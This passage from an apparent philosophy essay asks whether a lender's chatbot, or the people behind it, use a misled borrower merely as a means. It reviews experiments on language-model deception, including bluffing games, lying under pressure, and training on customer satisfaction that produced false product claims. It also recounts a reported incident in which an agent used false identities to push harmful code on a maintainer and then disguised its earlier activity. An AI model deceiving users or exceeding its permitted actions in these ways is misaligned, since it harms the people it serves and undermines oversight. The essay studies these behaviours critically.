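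The indifference might belong to a person instead, such as a manager who deploys the chatbot without caring whether its answers are right. But the error case need not involve such a person. The employee who forgot to attach the fee schedule may care a good deal about accuracy, and might have attached it at once if a colleague had reminded him.

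## Experiments on whether models deceive in pursuit of a goal

In goal-directed deception, a system produces a false or misleading output because the resulting false belief serves its goal. On Kerstein's account, the chatbot could have used Maya only if its reply came about in roughly this way. To find out whether it did, researchers have to control what information a model has and what a falsehood would achieve, then see when falsehoods appear.

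### Three tests

Three findings about the chatbot would separate the target case from the error case:

1. *Knowledge*: the system has the true information, and its output in other settings reflects it.
2. *Benefit*: the falsehood appears where a false belief would serve the goal, and appears less often where it would not.
3. *Change*: when someone alters or removes the goal and leaves the facts alone, the falsehood alters or disappears too.

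The error case fails the knowledge test because nobody attached the fee schedule. Passing that test is weak evidence of deception, though, because a model can misread a table of fees in its instructions. A model can also easily pass the benefit test by accident, since comforting falsehoods about fees help a lender whether they come from a plan or a habit.

The change test is the most informative because it holds everything constant except the goal. In the instruction case, engineers could tell the chatbot to reduce the number of paused loans, and it would probably still reply "free" because the manager's line requires that answer. The habit in the training case might well survive such an instruction too. The engineers would have to retrain the model with a different reward to see whether the falsehoods stopped.

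The clerk adopted the retention target as an end, but even a system that passed all three tests might not have adopted its target that way.

### Games in which a false message pays

Early evidence that language models deceive without instruction was mostly anecdotal. In one much-repeated story from 2023, GPT-4 pretended to be visually impaired during a safety evaluation so that a gig worker on TaskRabbit would solve a CAPTCHA for it. Taylor and Bergen (2025) looked for more systematic evidence in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, and published their hypotheses and methods before collecting data.

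Their definition of deception comes from research on animals and leaves out intentions. A model's output is deceptive if it communicates the opposite of a truth the model has from its training or prompt, and if it would help the model follow its instructions when a trusting, rational recipient acts on it. A bird that feigns injury deceives in this sense without thinking about what a predator believes. The definition includes both the knowledge test and the benefit test.

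Taylor and Bergen had 18 models play a game called Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if the two players' choices match and the other wins if they differ. The model chose A or B, wrote a message to the other player, and then the other player was to choose. Suppose the model wins on a match and has chosen A. If its message announces B, a trusting opponent, who wants the choices to differ, will pick A and lose. Nobody told the models to mislead. Taylor and Bergen counted a misrepresentation whenever the message announced one option and the model had chosen the other, and they compared the basic game with four variations:

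- In a game they call Nihilism, every outcome pays both players nothing.
- In Stag Hunt, both players do best by choosing A together, while B is the safe choice.
- In a version with a different turn order, the opponent has already chosen, so the message can't affect anything.
- In another version, the prompt adds the sentence "Remember that lying is morally wrong".

Each model played each version 144 times. One person classified the messages without knowing which version they came from, and another model classified them independently. A second person settled most of the disagreements.

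All 18 models misrepresented their choices in at least some conditions. Eleven did so significantly more often in Matching Pennies than in Nihilism, but Taylor and Bergen report that the effect of the payoffs remained significant in only four models after correcting for multiple comparisons. Eleven models also misrepresented their choices more often when the message could still influence the opponent. The reminder about lying significantly reduced misrepresentation in eight models. GPT-4 Turbo stopped misrepresenting its choices, while Llama 3 70B kept doing so at a fairly high rate.

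The highest rates of false messages in Matching Pennies were around 50%, the rate expected of an ideally rational player against an equally rational opponent. If the message were always false, the opponent could reverse it. Taylor and Bergen say the models may have been playing rationally in this sense, but that they would need much stronger evidence to establish it.

Of the laboratory designs here, this one comes closest to the change test. The model's own choice was in the conversation when it wrote the message, so it had access to the truth. Changing the turn order keeps the payoffs the same and removes only the benefit of sending a false message, and eleven models then sent false messages less often. A model's general tendency to contradict itself wouldn't explain that drop, and a habit like the one in the training case would explain it only if the habit depended on who moves first.

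Stag Hunt fits the pattern less well. The results list four models that misrepresented more in Matching Pennies than in Stag Hunt, though the paper's discussion mentions only one. This may be partly because a false message can also be useful in Stag Hunt. Models announced the cooperative option but chose the safe one in 244 trials, and did the reverse in 66. Taylor and Bergen also suggest that the models may handle the payoff numbers badly, since Stag Hunt's payoffs resemble those in Matching Pennies more than zeros do.

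Models that scored better on separate reasoning tests tended to adjust more to the situation. Taylor and Bergen found that scores on a test of causal understanding had a correlation of 0.57 with the adjustment measured against Nihilism and 0.59 with the adjustment measured against the changed turn order. They can't tell whether better reasoning causes this, because reasoning models also receive more training and may just follow instructions better.

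For Maya, the setting is a bigger limitation. People who sit down to a competitive game usually expect bluffing and have little reason to complain when the other player bluffs, but a borrower who asks about a fee hasn't agreed to be bluffed. The models have probably also met games like these in their training text, and Taylor and Bergen accept that a model may recognize the structure and take on a deceptive persona. Wording matters a good deal too, since misrepresentation by Llama 3 70B in Matching Pennies fell significantly when they stated explicitly what the other player knew. No human received the messages, so the experiment measures a tendency to send false messages, not whether anybody would believe them.

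The variations also remove the model's reason to state a falsehood without giving it a reason to state a different one, whereas the lender's engineers did both. A falsehood that changes direction when the goal changes is stronger evidence than one that only becomes rarer, since a model might be more accurate in Nihilism because that game is simpler.

Taylor and Bergen say their results don't bear on whether models have intentions or scheme for goals of their own. The models pursued points because a prompt set up a game with points. That may satisfy the causal definitions of intention, but it doesn't show that any model adopted the points as its end.

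### Asking about belief separately

In a game, the researcher can check a model's statement against the choice it has just made, but a false answer about the world may only be a mistake. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates lies from mistakes by questioning a model twice, once neutrally and once under pressure.

Each of the roughly 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. Ren and colleagues ask the model a neutral question three times to establish what they call its belief. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions to check whether the answers are consistent. A pressure prompt then puts the model in a situation where a false statement would be convenient, such as writing a press statement. Another model extracts the claim in each answer, and a program compares them. A statement that contradicts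 the belief counts as a lie, but evasive answers don't, and neither do cases where the neutral answers disagree with one another.

This procedure handles the error case correctly. If the lender's chatbot answered three neutral questions with three different fees, it would have no belief to contradict. If it said "free" every time, its reply to Maya would match its belief and count as honest, though inaccurate.

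Under pressure, Grok 2 lied in 63% of examples by this measure, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. No model in the main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46% of examples. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lied more often (the correlation with honesty was −0.60). The individual scores date from early 2025 and may not hold today, since developers have released many newer models. The opposite trends in accuracy and honesty are more useful than those scores.

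Ren and colleagues define lying as contradicting a belief in order to make someone accept the contrary, but they built that purpose into the examples and didn't check for it in the model. The examples supply the purpose in very different ways. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes their six types. One gives the model private facts and encourages it to give the user a false account, another supplies a draft containing falsehoods and asks for more, and a third asks outright for disinformation. A model that complies has followed instructions, much as the lender's chatbot does in the instruction case. Compliance wouldn't excuse a person, since a press officer who writes a false statement at his employer's request is still lying. But the model's compliance is poor evidence that it had any purpose besides doing as the prompt asked.

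Role-play also makes these experiments harder to interpret. Ren and colleagues left out obvious fiction because they thought silly examples might not trigger real deceit, but many of their prompts still give the model a part to play. They later asked GPT-4o whether it had told the truth, in a way meant to remove the pressure and take it out of the persona. Its answers agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the clear cases. Ren and colleagues take this as confirmation that the benchmark picks out lies, but we would equally expect this agreement if the model had been playing a character and, once out of the role, said that the character's statements were false.

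MASK also compares pressure with no pressure, but it doesn't vary the goal the model is pressured to pursue. If a prompt for a company's press statement produced a false low figure, a further test would be whether a prompt for a rival's press statement produced a false high one. For general facts, MASK gives better evidence than the games do about whether the model knows its statement is false, but weaker evidence about whether the falsehood changes with the goal.

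### Training models to satisfy customers

The habit in Maya's training case came from rewarding conversations that kept customers. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after similar training, which rewarded them according to how satisfied a user was right after the conversation. The models acted as shopping assistants for a user who wanted a product with a certain feature, such as 5G support, but could see only the prices. The assistant's private information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or left this blank.

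For Llama-3-8b, the table gives the share of conversations in which the assistant claimed that the product had the feature:

| Assistant's information | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, most of the assistant's claims about a missing feature were false, although it had access to the information. More than 80% of its replies received the top satisfaction rating, a rise of 48%.

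Liang and colleagues wanted to know whether the model had lost track of the truth or had stopped reporting it. They asked it multiple-choice questions about the same features and took the probability it gave to an answer as its belief. They then calculated a Bullshit Index:

*BI = 1 − |r|*

Here *r* is the correlation between the probability the model gives to a statement when questioned separately and whether it makes that statement to the user. Suppose a chatbot is asked 100 questions like "Is this service free?" Questioned neutrally, it gives "yes" a 90% probability for half of them and 10% for the other half. If it tells customers "yes" for exactly the first half, *r* is 1 and the index is 0. If it also says "yes" to 40 of the others, *r* falls to about 0.33 and the index rises to 0.67. A chatbot that reversed every answer would have an *r* of −1 and an index of 0, because a systematic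 liar's statements depend on what it takes to be true as closely as an honest speaker's do.

The index rose by 0.285 with training. The probabilities in the multiple-choice answers shifted much less than the claims did, so Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth rather than confused about it. At least for these two models, this answers a question that the Glasgow argument about ChatGPT left open, because their claims differed from what they could still produce when questioned another way.

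The index doesn't quite measure indifference, though. A salesman who knows his stock perfectly and tells almost every customer that the product has what she wants would score near 1, because his claims hardly depend on his beliefs. Yet each false "yes" is an ordinary lie told to make a sale. Frankfurt's bullshitter would get the same score. The figures in the table fit either description. Rerunning the trained model with a different goal would help to tell the two apart, but the design doesn't include this.

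Some of the harm to users came from true statements. Liang and colleagues labelled replies for paltering, which means using true statements to mislead, as when an investment adviser mentions a fund's strong returns and omits its risks. They estimated how much each kind of misleading speech lowered the value of the choices evaluators made. The estimated loss from paltering rose from 0.49 before training to 0.89 after, while the loss from unverified claims stayed at about 0.5 to 0.6. Paltering isn't a lie on Kant's definitions, since the speaker declares nothing untrue, but it can steer a customer as effectively as a lie.

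Another part of the study is closer to the case of the lender's chatbot, which also has two parties to serve. Liang and colleagues gave several commercial and open models prompts that made them represent both a user who wanted honest advice and an institution with its own interests. Unverified claims rose by 26.1 percentage points in GPT-4o-mini and 26.7 in Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared with the ordinary prompts. This is useful evidence that a conflict of interest in the prompt is enough to change what a model tells people. It is weaker evidence of deception, because a model labelled the replies, and people who labelled the same kinds of reply barely agreed with one another (between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The labelling model did agree with the majority of people in 70% to 90% of cases.

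### Conversations with a sales target

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied whole conversations in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*. In one task, a model plays a seller whose prompt gives it the true features of a house and the goal of getting a buyer to come to a showing. This is the same as Maya's target case except for the property. In the other tasks, a nutritionist promotes healthy habits, a charity worker asks for a donation, and two negotiators divide a set of items. Eight models played the persuader, and another model played a trusting listener.

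Abdulhai and colleagues measure how far a conversation moves the listener's beliefs away from the truth. They calculate the distance between the listener's beliefs and the facts before and after the conversation, then divide the increase by the number of turns the persuader took. Of the five measures they tried, this one correlated best with people's ratings of how deceptive a conversation was (0.79, against 0.74 for the next best), though the comparison used 20 annotators and 60 conversations.

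A judging model marked about 26% of the persuaders' turns as deceptive, although the persuaders had not been told to deceive. The average score on the belief measure, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.41. This score isn't a rate of lying, because the unscaled measure can be negative when a conversation brings the listener closer to the truth.

The belief measure is good at finding people whom a conversation has misled, but it can't show why the conversation misled them. Suppose Maya begins by thinking it equally likely that pausing is free or not, and after one reply is certain that it is free. Her belief has moved half the possible distance away from the truth, so the unscaled score is 0.5 in the error, instruction, training and target cases alike. The seller's true information helps somewhat, since a model with the features of the house in its prompt is less likely to get them wrong by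 mistake.

Evidence about purpose has to come from comparisons between prompts and between models. In the house task, Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.67 with further training to follow instructions and 0.20 without it. (One passage in the paper gives 0.52 instead of 0.67, but the results table gives 0.67, which matches the stated rise of 235%.) Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the model without this training may be unable to engage with the strategic side of selling. In the nutrition task, further training reduced the smaller Llama model's score from 0.44 to 0.13.

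They read this as a sign that trained models deceive when deceiving helps with the task. Their table only partly supports this reading. They count bargaining among the strategic tasks in which trained models often become more deceptive, but in that task the larger Llama model scored 0.31 with or without the training, and the smaller one's score fell from 0.33 to 0.16. Among these pairs of models, the rise appears only in the house-selling task. The tasks also differ in many ways besides how useful a falsehood is, so comparing house selling with diet advice doesn't isolate the effect of the goal.

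Explicit prompts gave mixed results too. In the bargaining task, telling models to deceive made them much more misleading, by more than 0.6 in the strongest cases, but this shows little more than that they could do it. Telling them to maximize their own result made them *less* misleading than the default prompt did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if a stronger goal simply produced more deception. Abdulhai and colleagues think that a clear goal may leave less room for misleading talk, and report that the same prompt can increase misleading talk in tasks with vaguer goals.

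In their last experiment, they trained a small Llama model further on the house task with a penalty for misleading the listener. Its score fell to 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-trained model. Its success at the task was somewhat lower (0.40 against 0.53), though the scores vary so much between conversations that the difference may not mean much. This is about as close as one can get to the change test for a habit that comes from training. If the developer in Maya's training case had penalized misleading replies as well as rewarding customer loyalty, the chatbot would probably have produced fewer misleading replies. Reminding models to be truthful was less dependable. With a reminder, Llama 3 70B scored 0.75 on the house task, while Gemma 2 27B scored 0.33.

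### Whether these methods measure belief

The knowledge test needs a way to find out what a model has stored, and the experiments use different proxies for this. Taylor and Bergen rely on what is in the conversation, Ren and colleagues on consistent answers to neutral questions, and Liang and colleagues on the probability of the first fragment of a multiple-choice answer. All of these are outputs or close to outputs. A model may give the textbook answer to a neutral question because people who ask neutral questions usually get textbook answers, and give a customer a salesman's answer because customers usually get those. On that view, both answers are habits of speech rather than the model's real opinion.

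Ren and colleagues reply that their definition doesn't require belief in the full human sense. If a model uses the fact that Paris is the capital of France both when asked for the capital and when asked for directions to it, the fact guides its answers as a belief would. They found that larger models pass their consistency checks more often. Their working definition is reasonable, and it covers the target case, where the chatbot would give the correct fee if the engineers deleted the target. But it tests knowledge by what the model would output in other circumstances, so a philosopher who thinks belief is something more will not accept the word "lie".

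Researchers can try to get around this problem by looking inside the network with probes, which are small programs trained to read from its internal activity whether, for example, a statement is true. But a probe can pick up something that tends to accompany truth in its training examples, such as how often people repeat a claim, and then fail when a common claim is false or a rare one is true. Even an accurate probe shows only that the network contains the information, and containing information isn't enough for belief.

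Experiments that alter the internal activity are more informative, because they show whether it affects what the model produces. Ren and colleagues ran models with instructions to be honest or dishonest, recorded the difference inside the network, and then trained small adjustments that pushed the activity towards the honest side. Honesty scores rose by 6.6% in Llama-2-7B and 13.1% in Llama-2-13B. So something inside these models influences whether they contradict their neutral answers, and people can change it directly. But because the researchers found it by comparing instructions, it may reflect the way an honest assistant speaks rather than a comparison between what the model says and what it takes to be true. Simply instructing the models to be honest and truthful had a similar effect, raising scores by 12.2% in the smaller model and 8.8% in the larger.

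### An agent that deceived a software maintainer

In laboratory experiments, the "person" a model deals with is usually another program. The exception most relevant to using people happened by accident. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well AI agents solve a cybersecurity challenge. An agent here is a model that uses tools and works through many steps without a person approving each one. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards to see the most the models could do.

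According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), ten of the 122 runs in late July included unauthorised actions that targeted real people or organisations, 19 in all. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run. Most of the 19 were part of a single sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent.

In that effort, the agent tried to get harmful code into a publicly used software project. It created several false identities and used them to press the maintainer, who decides which changes the project accepts, to approve the code. When somebody objected in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI says that the agent "was never instructed to deceive" and that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task.

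The benefit test seems easily met here, although the agent was wrong about the benefit. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) explains that the agent mistakenly believed infecting the project would give it control of a system in the exercise. A false belief can still guide deception, and by the agent's reasoning, the maintainer's approval served its goal. The edits are the best evidence on the knowledge test, because an agent that had lost track of what its code did would have had no reason to make the code look innocent after a challenge.

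Nobody has reported a rerun with a different goal, so the change test is missing. The conditions did vary by accident, because in a number of runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its limits. AISI found similar behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed, which suggests that the deception wasn't only a last resort when the task seemed impossible. AISI is cautious about how often this might happen elsewhere, since it observed a small number of events under unusual conditions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, is to carry out an independent review, and ETV Bharat's *UK AI Safety Body Finds OpenAI, Anthropic Agents Breached Security Rules* (2026) reports that Anthropic is conducting its own investigation.

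This case differs from the loan cases in where the purposes came from. AISI gave the agent its final goal, solving the challenge, but no one gave it the goal of winning over this particular maintainer. The agent arrived at that goal while looking for a way to solve the challenge, so no one else's instruction explains the content of its falsehoods. A Kantian can accept all of this and still ask whether the agent adopted the final goal or merely operated under it, because a chess program also works out means to a given goal. But the agent's means included a person's trust, and a philosopher who requires only intentions and ends, as Kerstein does, would find this case harder to dismiss than Maya's.

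It matters whether the agent believed the maintainer was real. AISI says it can't yet be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test, and that its analysis so far gives a mixed picture. If the agent reasoned about the maintainer as a character in an exercise, it resembles Kleingeld's woman at the festival, and on Kleingeld's approach it didn't use him, even if it reasons practically. If it ignored good evidence that he was real, it is more like the researcher who is to blame for falsely believing that she has someone's consent.

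A student at the University of Texas at Dallas raised the alarm. Two of the agent's accounts argued with him in public, and SC Media reports that he later said he hadn't known they were AI agents and had begun to doubt his own conclusions. He then tested the code safely and confirmed that he had been right. The agent needed the maintainer's approval, but it needed the student only to stop objecting. On Kerstein's account, that makes him more like the spectator whom the usher pushes aside than the patient whose organs the surgeon wants. The agent's falsehoods misled him for a while, and he may well have been wronged without being used.

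## Whether the developer or deployer uses the person misled

Even if a chatbot can't use anyone, somebody may still use Maya through it. People wrote its instructions, chose its training and put it on the lender's website, and nobody doubts that they act on maxims. We can't observe those maxims, so each one below is the principle that best fits what the person did in the story. For each maxim, we can ask whether Maya serves its end and whether her consent makes any difference to the plan.

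### The manager who orders the falsehood

In the instruction case, the manager's maxim might be "When a customer asks about pausing, I will have the chatbot tell her it is free, in order to keep her." Maya serves his end by staying. She can't agree to serve it in this way, because the plan works only while she doesn't know about the fee. The case is the same as Kant's false promise, except that a chatbot makes the false statement.

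The manager uses Maya even if he has never heard of her. He wrote the line months before she typed her question, but his reasoning included whichever customers ask about pausing, and Maya is one of them. Similarly, a shopkeeper who tampers with his scales uses everyone who buys flour from him, including customers he never meets. Kleingeld's woman at the festival, by contrast, used nobody because her reasoning included only a bag.

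He might also protest that he told Maya nothing, since the words came from the chatbot. Monti (2026) gives this excuse some support in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, which draws on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. For Habermas, a speaker claims that what she says is true, that it is appropriate, and that she means it. Monti argues that a chatbot can't make the last claim in the way a person does, because it has no inner states for its words to match. But Maya takes the reply as the lender's word about its own fee, not as the chatbot's opinion, and the lender put the chatbot on its website so that customers would take its replies that way. We likewise hold a shopkeeper responsible for a false price on a shelf label, even though a label can't be sincere.

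Other employees may share the wrong. Suppose a technician installs the manager's line, knowing that it is false. The lender uses the technician as a means, with his consent, but Kleingeld points out that people who consent have duties too, and that nobody should agree to be an accomplice in deception. If the technician reasons that misleading customers will keep him in his job, he also uses Maya merely as a means. If he instead installs lines without reading them, he doesn't use her, though he may be careless.

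### The deployer who knows the error rate

In a variation on the error case, the lender tests the chatbot before launch and finds that 3 in 100 of its answers about fees are wrong. The lender launches it anyway, on the maxim "When a chatbot costs less than staff and is usually right, I will use it, in order to save money." Maya serves this end because the lender needn't pay a person to answer the questions she types. So the lender uses her as a means, much as a supermarket uses shoppers who scan their own groceries.

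Her false belief, however, does not help the lender achieve its end. The lender would save just as much money if the errors stopped, whereas the manager in the instruction case would not get what he wanted if Maya learned the truth. The errors are a side effect of the lender's plan that harms customers.

That doesn't yet clear the lender. On Kleingeld's account, a person who consents to being used has to know what the use will require of her. Maya doesn't know that she is running a 3% risk of a wrong answer about her money. Suppose the lender keeps this from her on the maxim "When customers would avoid the chatbot if they knew its error rate, I will hide the rate, in order to save on staff." Her ignorance is now part of the plan, as the cheated lender's is in Kant's example. So a deployer can know the error rate and offer the service without using anyone merely as a means, but not if it hides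 the rate so that people will keep using the service.

Errors can also become useful to a company after launch. Suppose the complaints log shows two recurring mistakes. Some replies state that pausing is free, and others that it closes the account, which frightens customers away. Staff correct the second mistake within a day. A manager notices that the first keeps customers and leaves it alone. Nobody wrote the falsehood, but from then on it appears because the manager prefers it to the truth. If Maya asks her question the following week, the manager uses her merely as a means, even though the sentence first appeared by accident. Whether someone uses the reader of a sentence therefore depends on why the sentence is still there as well as how it arose.

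A lender that never opens the log is harder to judge, because Kleingeld's replies to her critics support two different answers. Her negligent mine owner doesn't use the neighbour whose well he poisons, because he wants nothing from her. But a man who ignores a woman's visible discomfort can't defend himself by saying that he believed she consented. The lender wants Maya's custom and needs her agreement to get it. If it is careless about what its customers hear, it is careless about whether they consent, which makes it more like the man who ignores discomfort. How much more depends on what the lender ignored. The resemblance is stronger when the lender has a hundred unread complaints about a profitable fee, because it has evidence available and a motive not to look, than when an employee without such evidence or motive forgets to attach one document.

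### Notices, forecasts and timetables

Many chatbots come with a notice such as "AI can make mistakes". Google offered such a notice as a defence in a German case, which prompted Boyd (2026) to consider, in *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?*, whether these words remove responsibility. He imagines that you ask a friend for directions to a restaurant too new to be on the map. The friend gives them confidently, adding that he is only human. The directions are wrong, and when you complain, he replies that you should have checked. Boyd thinks you are still owed an apology, because a friend who was worried about being wrong could have kept quiet or taken the statement back.

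The comparison is a little unfair to the lender. Everyone knows that friends make mistakes, so the friend's remark is uninformative, whereas some customers don't know that a chatbot can invent a fee. The notice can therefore be a real warning, but a warning isn't a request for consent. A shopper who walks past a "wet floor" sign has a weaker complaint if she slips, but she hasn't agreed to benefit the shop by falling.

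Kleingeld holds that a person genuinely consents only if she knows which end she is to serve, how the other party plans to use her and what this will require of her. Maya learns none of this from the notice. In the instruction case, the notice makes matters worse because it leads her to expect that any false answer will be a mistake. In the version with the hidden error rate, she learns that errors happen but not that they affect 3 in 100 answers about fees. A better notice would give that figure, link to the fee schedule and offer a telephone number.

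Kleingeld compares her account with the rules for medical research, which require researchers to use procedures designed to ensure that participants receive and understand the relevant information and take part voluntarily. A line of grey type under a text box is a poor way to do this, and participation is hardly voluntary if the chatbot is the only way to reach the lender. She leaves open whether consent to a general policy implies consent to its particular applications, which matters if Maya ticked a box about AI errors when she took out the loan. But even if general consent covers individual mistakes, it doesn't cover a falsehood that a manager orders, because that isn't a mistake.

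Some notices also ask people to double-check the answer. Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, defends a similar rule. He thinks we can use language models responsibly for things within our "epistemic reach", meaning things we could find out for ourselves with enough time and effort. For example, we can run a piece of computer code to see whether it works. The rule is good advice for Maya if the lender publishes its fees. But asking the chatbot was her way of checking the fee with the lender, and a notice that tells her to check again shifts the work to her without telling her where to find a reliable answer.

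If it is wrong to offer answers that one knows will sometimes be false, forecasters and railway companies seem to act wrongly too. A meteorologist knows that some of next month's forecasts will be false, and a railway company knows that some trains will run late. But it would be absurd to say that they use the public merely as means.

The verdicts so far don't imply that a meteorologist uses her listeners when her forecast is wrong. She gains nothing from the error, and she doesn't hide the uncertainty. If she forecasts a 70% chance of rain, listeners can decide for themselves whether to take an umbrella. Chatbot replies usually don't show how uncertain they are. Landes notes that language models state false things as confidently as true ones. A fixed notice appears under right and wrong answers alike, so it doesn't help Maya decide which replies to check. A chatbot with such a notice is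 like a meteorologist who announces every evening that tomorrow will be dry, with a footnote that forecasts can be wrong. She would be providing a bad service, but she still wouldn't be using anyone unless the false forecasts served some end of hers.

The verdicts do imply that publishing some timetables is wrong. Suppose a railway company advertises a journey time of 40 minutes, knowing that the journey takes 55, to win passengers from a coach company. It uses those passengers merely as means, even if its conditions of carriage mention possible delays.

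### The developer's reward and the manager's target

In the training case, the developer never asked for a falsehood. Its maxim might be "When a customer stays after a conversation, I will train the model to give more replies like the ones she got, in order to sell lenders a chatbot that keeps customers." Maya serves this end by staying, so the developer uses her as a means without dealing with her.

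Whether the developer uses her *merely* as a means depends on whether it treats her consent as a limit. The reward is the same whether a customer stays because the terms suit her or because she has a false belief about the fee. Unless the developer has a commitment against keeping people by misinforming them, it also meets the second clause of Kleingeld's definition.

This is less strict than it seems, because on Kleingeld's account the limit needn't appear in the agent's maxim. A furniture shop that pays its staff a commission also rewards sales without asking how they came about, but we don't usually say that it uses all its customers merely as means. It observes the limit if it would sack a salesman for lying and return the customer's money. So we should ask what the developer would do if it learned why customers stay. It might read samples of the conversations and penalize misleading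 replies, as Abdulhai and colleagues did with their model for selling houses. If it finds the false replies and keeps the reward as it is, it shows that it doesn't treat consent as a limit. A developer that never looks is in the same position as the lender with the unread log.

Developers also influence false statements by rewarding models for guessing when they don't know the answer. The maxim here might be "When a model is unsure, I will reward it for answering, in order to beat other developers' models on the usual tests." Maya has no role in this plan, since the developer would get the same score even if nobody ever asked the finished model a question. If a guess later costs her money, she may be a victim of the developer's neglect, but the developer hasn't used her.

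In the target case, the relevant person is the manager who typed the target. Suppose he had given it to the human clerk instead, and the clerk had lied to Maya to meet it. The manager would have used her merely as a means only if he wanted customers kept by such methods or would have been content with them. The same test applies with the chatbot. There may be no clerk-like agent to blame, but that doesn't change what the manager had in mind. If he sincerely expected accurate answers, he didn't use Maya merely as a means, although he may have been careless in not testing the chatbot. After the engineers show him that the falsehood depends on his target, he can no longer expect accurate answers. If he then leaves the target in place, his maxim becomes to keep customers by whatever the chatbot outputs.

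### The user, and recent Kantian work on AI use

Maya herself had a maxim, perhaps "When I need to know a fee, I will ask the lender's chatbot, to save time." She used nobody merely as a means when she acted on it. At worst she was imprudent, and the borrower in Kant's example would be no less guilty if the lender had been gullible.

Users bear more responsibility when others may be harmed. Mühlhoff (2026), in *What does "delegation" mean in LLM use*, argues that people may use language models only as tools. They must keep their own grasp of the facts, use their own judgement and be able to justify the resulting decision. Otherwise, he warns, delegation may become "moral abdication". In his two cases, a teacher grading students and a public authority terminating contracts, the user makes a decision about someone else. His standard would apply to a loan officer who lets a chatbot decide whose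 payments the lender will pause, but it is harsh for Maya, who risked only her own money.

Recent work that applies the Formula of Humanity to AI also concentrates on users. In 2024, Timothy Aylsworth and Clinton Castro argued that students who get ChatGPT to write their humanities essays violate a duty to themselves. On their view, writing such essays is a good and unique opportunity to cultivate one's humanity, meaning the capacity to govern oneself. Sticker (2026), in *The Formula of Humanity and AI Use*, objects that they shift between two senses of humanity, governing oneself and reasoning in general. He also thinks the argument would imply a duty to take a whole degree in the humanities, so that medical students would violate a duty to themselves. Aylsworth and Castro (2026) defend the argument in their reply, *Using AI, Using Humanity*. Either way, the argument has little to do with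 Maya, since looking up a fee involves little self-government.

Sticker suggests turning from what users do to themselves to how AI affects other people. He points to workers in countries such as Nigeria and Kenya who go through disturbing material to improve AI models, some for as little as $1.50 an hour. He also cites authors who brought a class action against the AI company Anthropic, which settled for $1.5 billion. They alleged that it had taken hundreds of thousands of copyrighted books and that its models then undercut their ability to earn a living by writing.

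Sticker's explanation of the wrong goes beyond the ban on using people merely as means. He argues that for a Kantian it can be good to be a means on one's own terms, because useful work gives people independence and self-esteem. Asylum seekers in the UK who may not work lack this good, and so would authors who could no longer sell their writing. Authors' complaint about losing their customers therefore differs from their complaint about having their books taken without permission. If Kleingeld is right that a thief uses the owner of the bag he takes, a company that takes the books uses their authors. Taking away their customers makes them unnecessary, which is almost the opposite of using them.

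The article doesn't discuss people misled by a model's output. Its claims concern how companies build models and whom the models replace, so they would hold even if every reply were accurate. Sticker says that someone who writes an essay with AI doesn't directly treat anyone as a mere means, though she may benefit from labour or books that a company obtained unjustly. Maya would be one such beneficiary if workers paid $1.50 an hour helped to train the chatbot she consulted. Sticker concludes that Kantians still need a model of responsibility and complicity for AI use.

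### Wrongs without use

Sometimes the false statement is about a third person. Suppose the reply to Maya falsely claims that Mr Osei, an adviser at the competitor, lost his licence for fraud. He has never spoken to the chatbot and doesn't know the conversation took place. In the error case, nobody uses him, because nobody's plans involve him or his reputation.

Suppose instead that the manager ordered the claim to stop customers from leaving. He uses Maya, because her false belief keeps her from leaving. It is less clear that he uses Mr Osei. The manager doesn't need Mr Osei to do anything and would be just as pleased if he didn't exist, so Mr Osei is more like the spectator whom Kerstein's usher pushes aside than like the mason who builds a house. But the manager does exploit Mr Osei's name. Kant treats a person's good name as something that belongs to him (6:295), so one could extend Kleingeld's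 reply about the thief and say that whoever exploits the name uses the man. I am reluctant to rely much on that extension, and Mr Osei's complaint doesn't depend on it.

Mr Osei has a complaint either way. Kant regards false defamation as a matter for the courts, and lists separate vices that violate the respect we owe other people, among them arrogance and ridicule (6:465–467). None of these requires using anyone, and neither does neglect. If Mr Osei writes to the lender and nobody answers because correcting the chatbot is a nuisance, the lender resembles the bystander who ignores the drowning stranger. The lender gains nothing from the damage to his reputation, but it fails to treat him as an end.

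Kant calls an unintentional breach of duty that we can still impute to someone *culpa*, or fault (6:224). The employee who forgot the fee schedule is a plausible example. He wanted nothing from Maya's mistake, but attaching the schedule was his job and he could have done it. Kant adds that how far we can impute an act to someone depends on the obstacles that person had to overcome (6:228). Attaching a file takes a minute, so the employee can't claim that the duty was hard to fulfil, although a manager who gave him forty such jobs that afternoon might bear some of the fault.

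Kant also holds that we can impute the bad results of an action to someone who acts wrongly, but not to someone who does only what he owes (6:228). If the lender tests the chatbot properly and keeps its documents up to date, a stray error is an accident, and the lender doesn't have to answer for it as its own deed, even though Maya loses money. If the lender skips tests it owes its customers, it does have to answer for her loss, even if nobody could have predicted the particular sentence that misled her.

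### The responsibility gap

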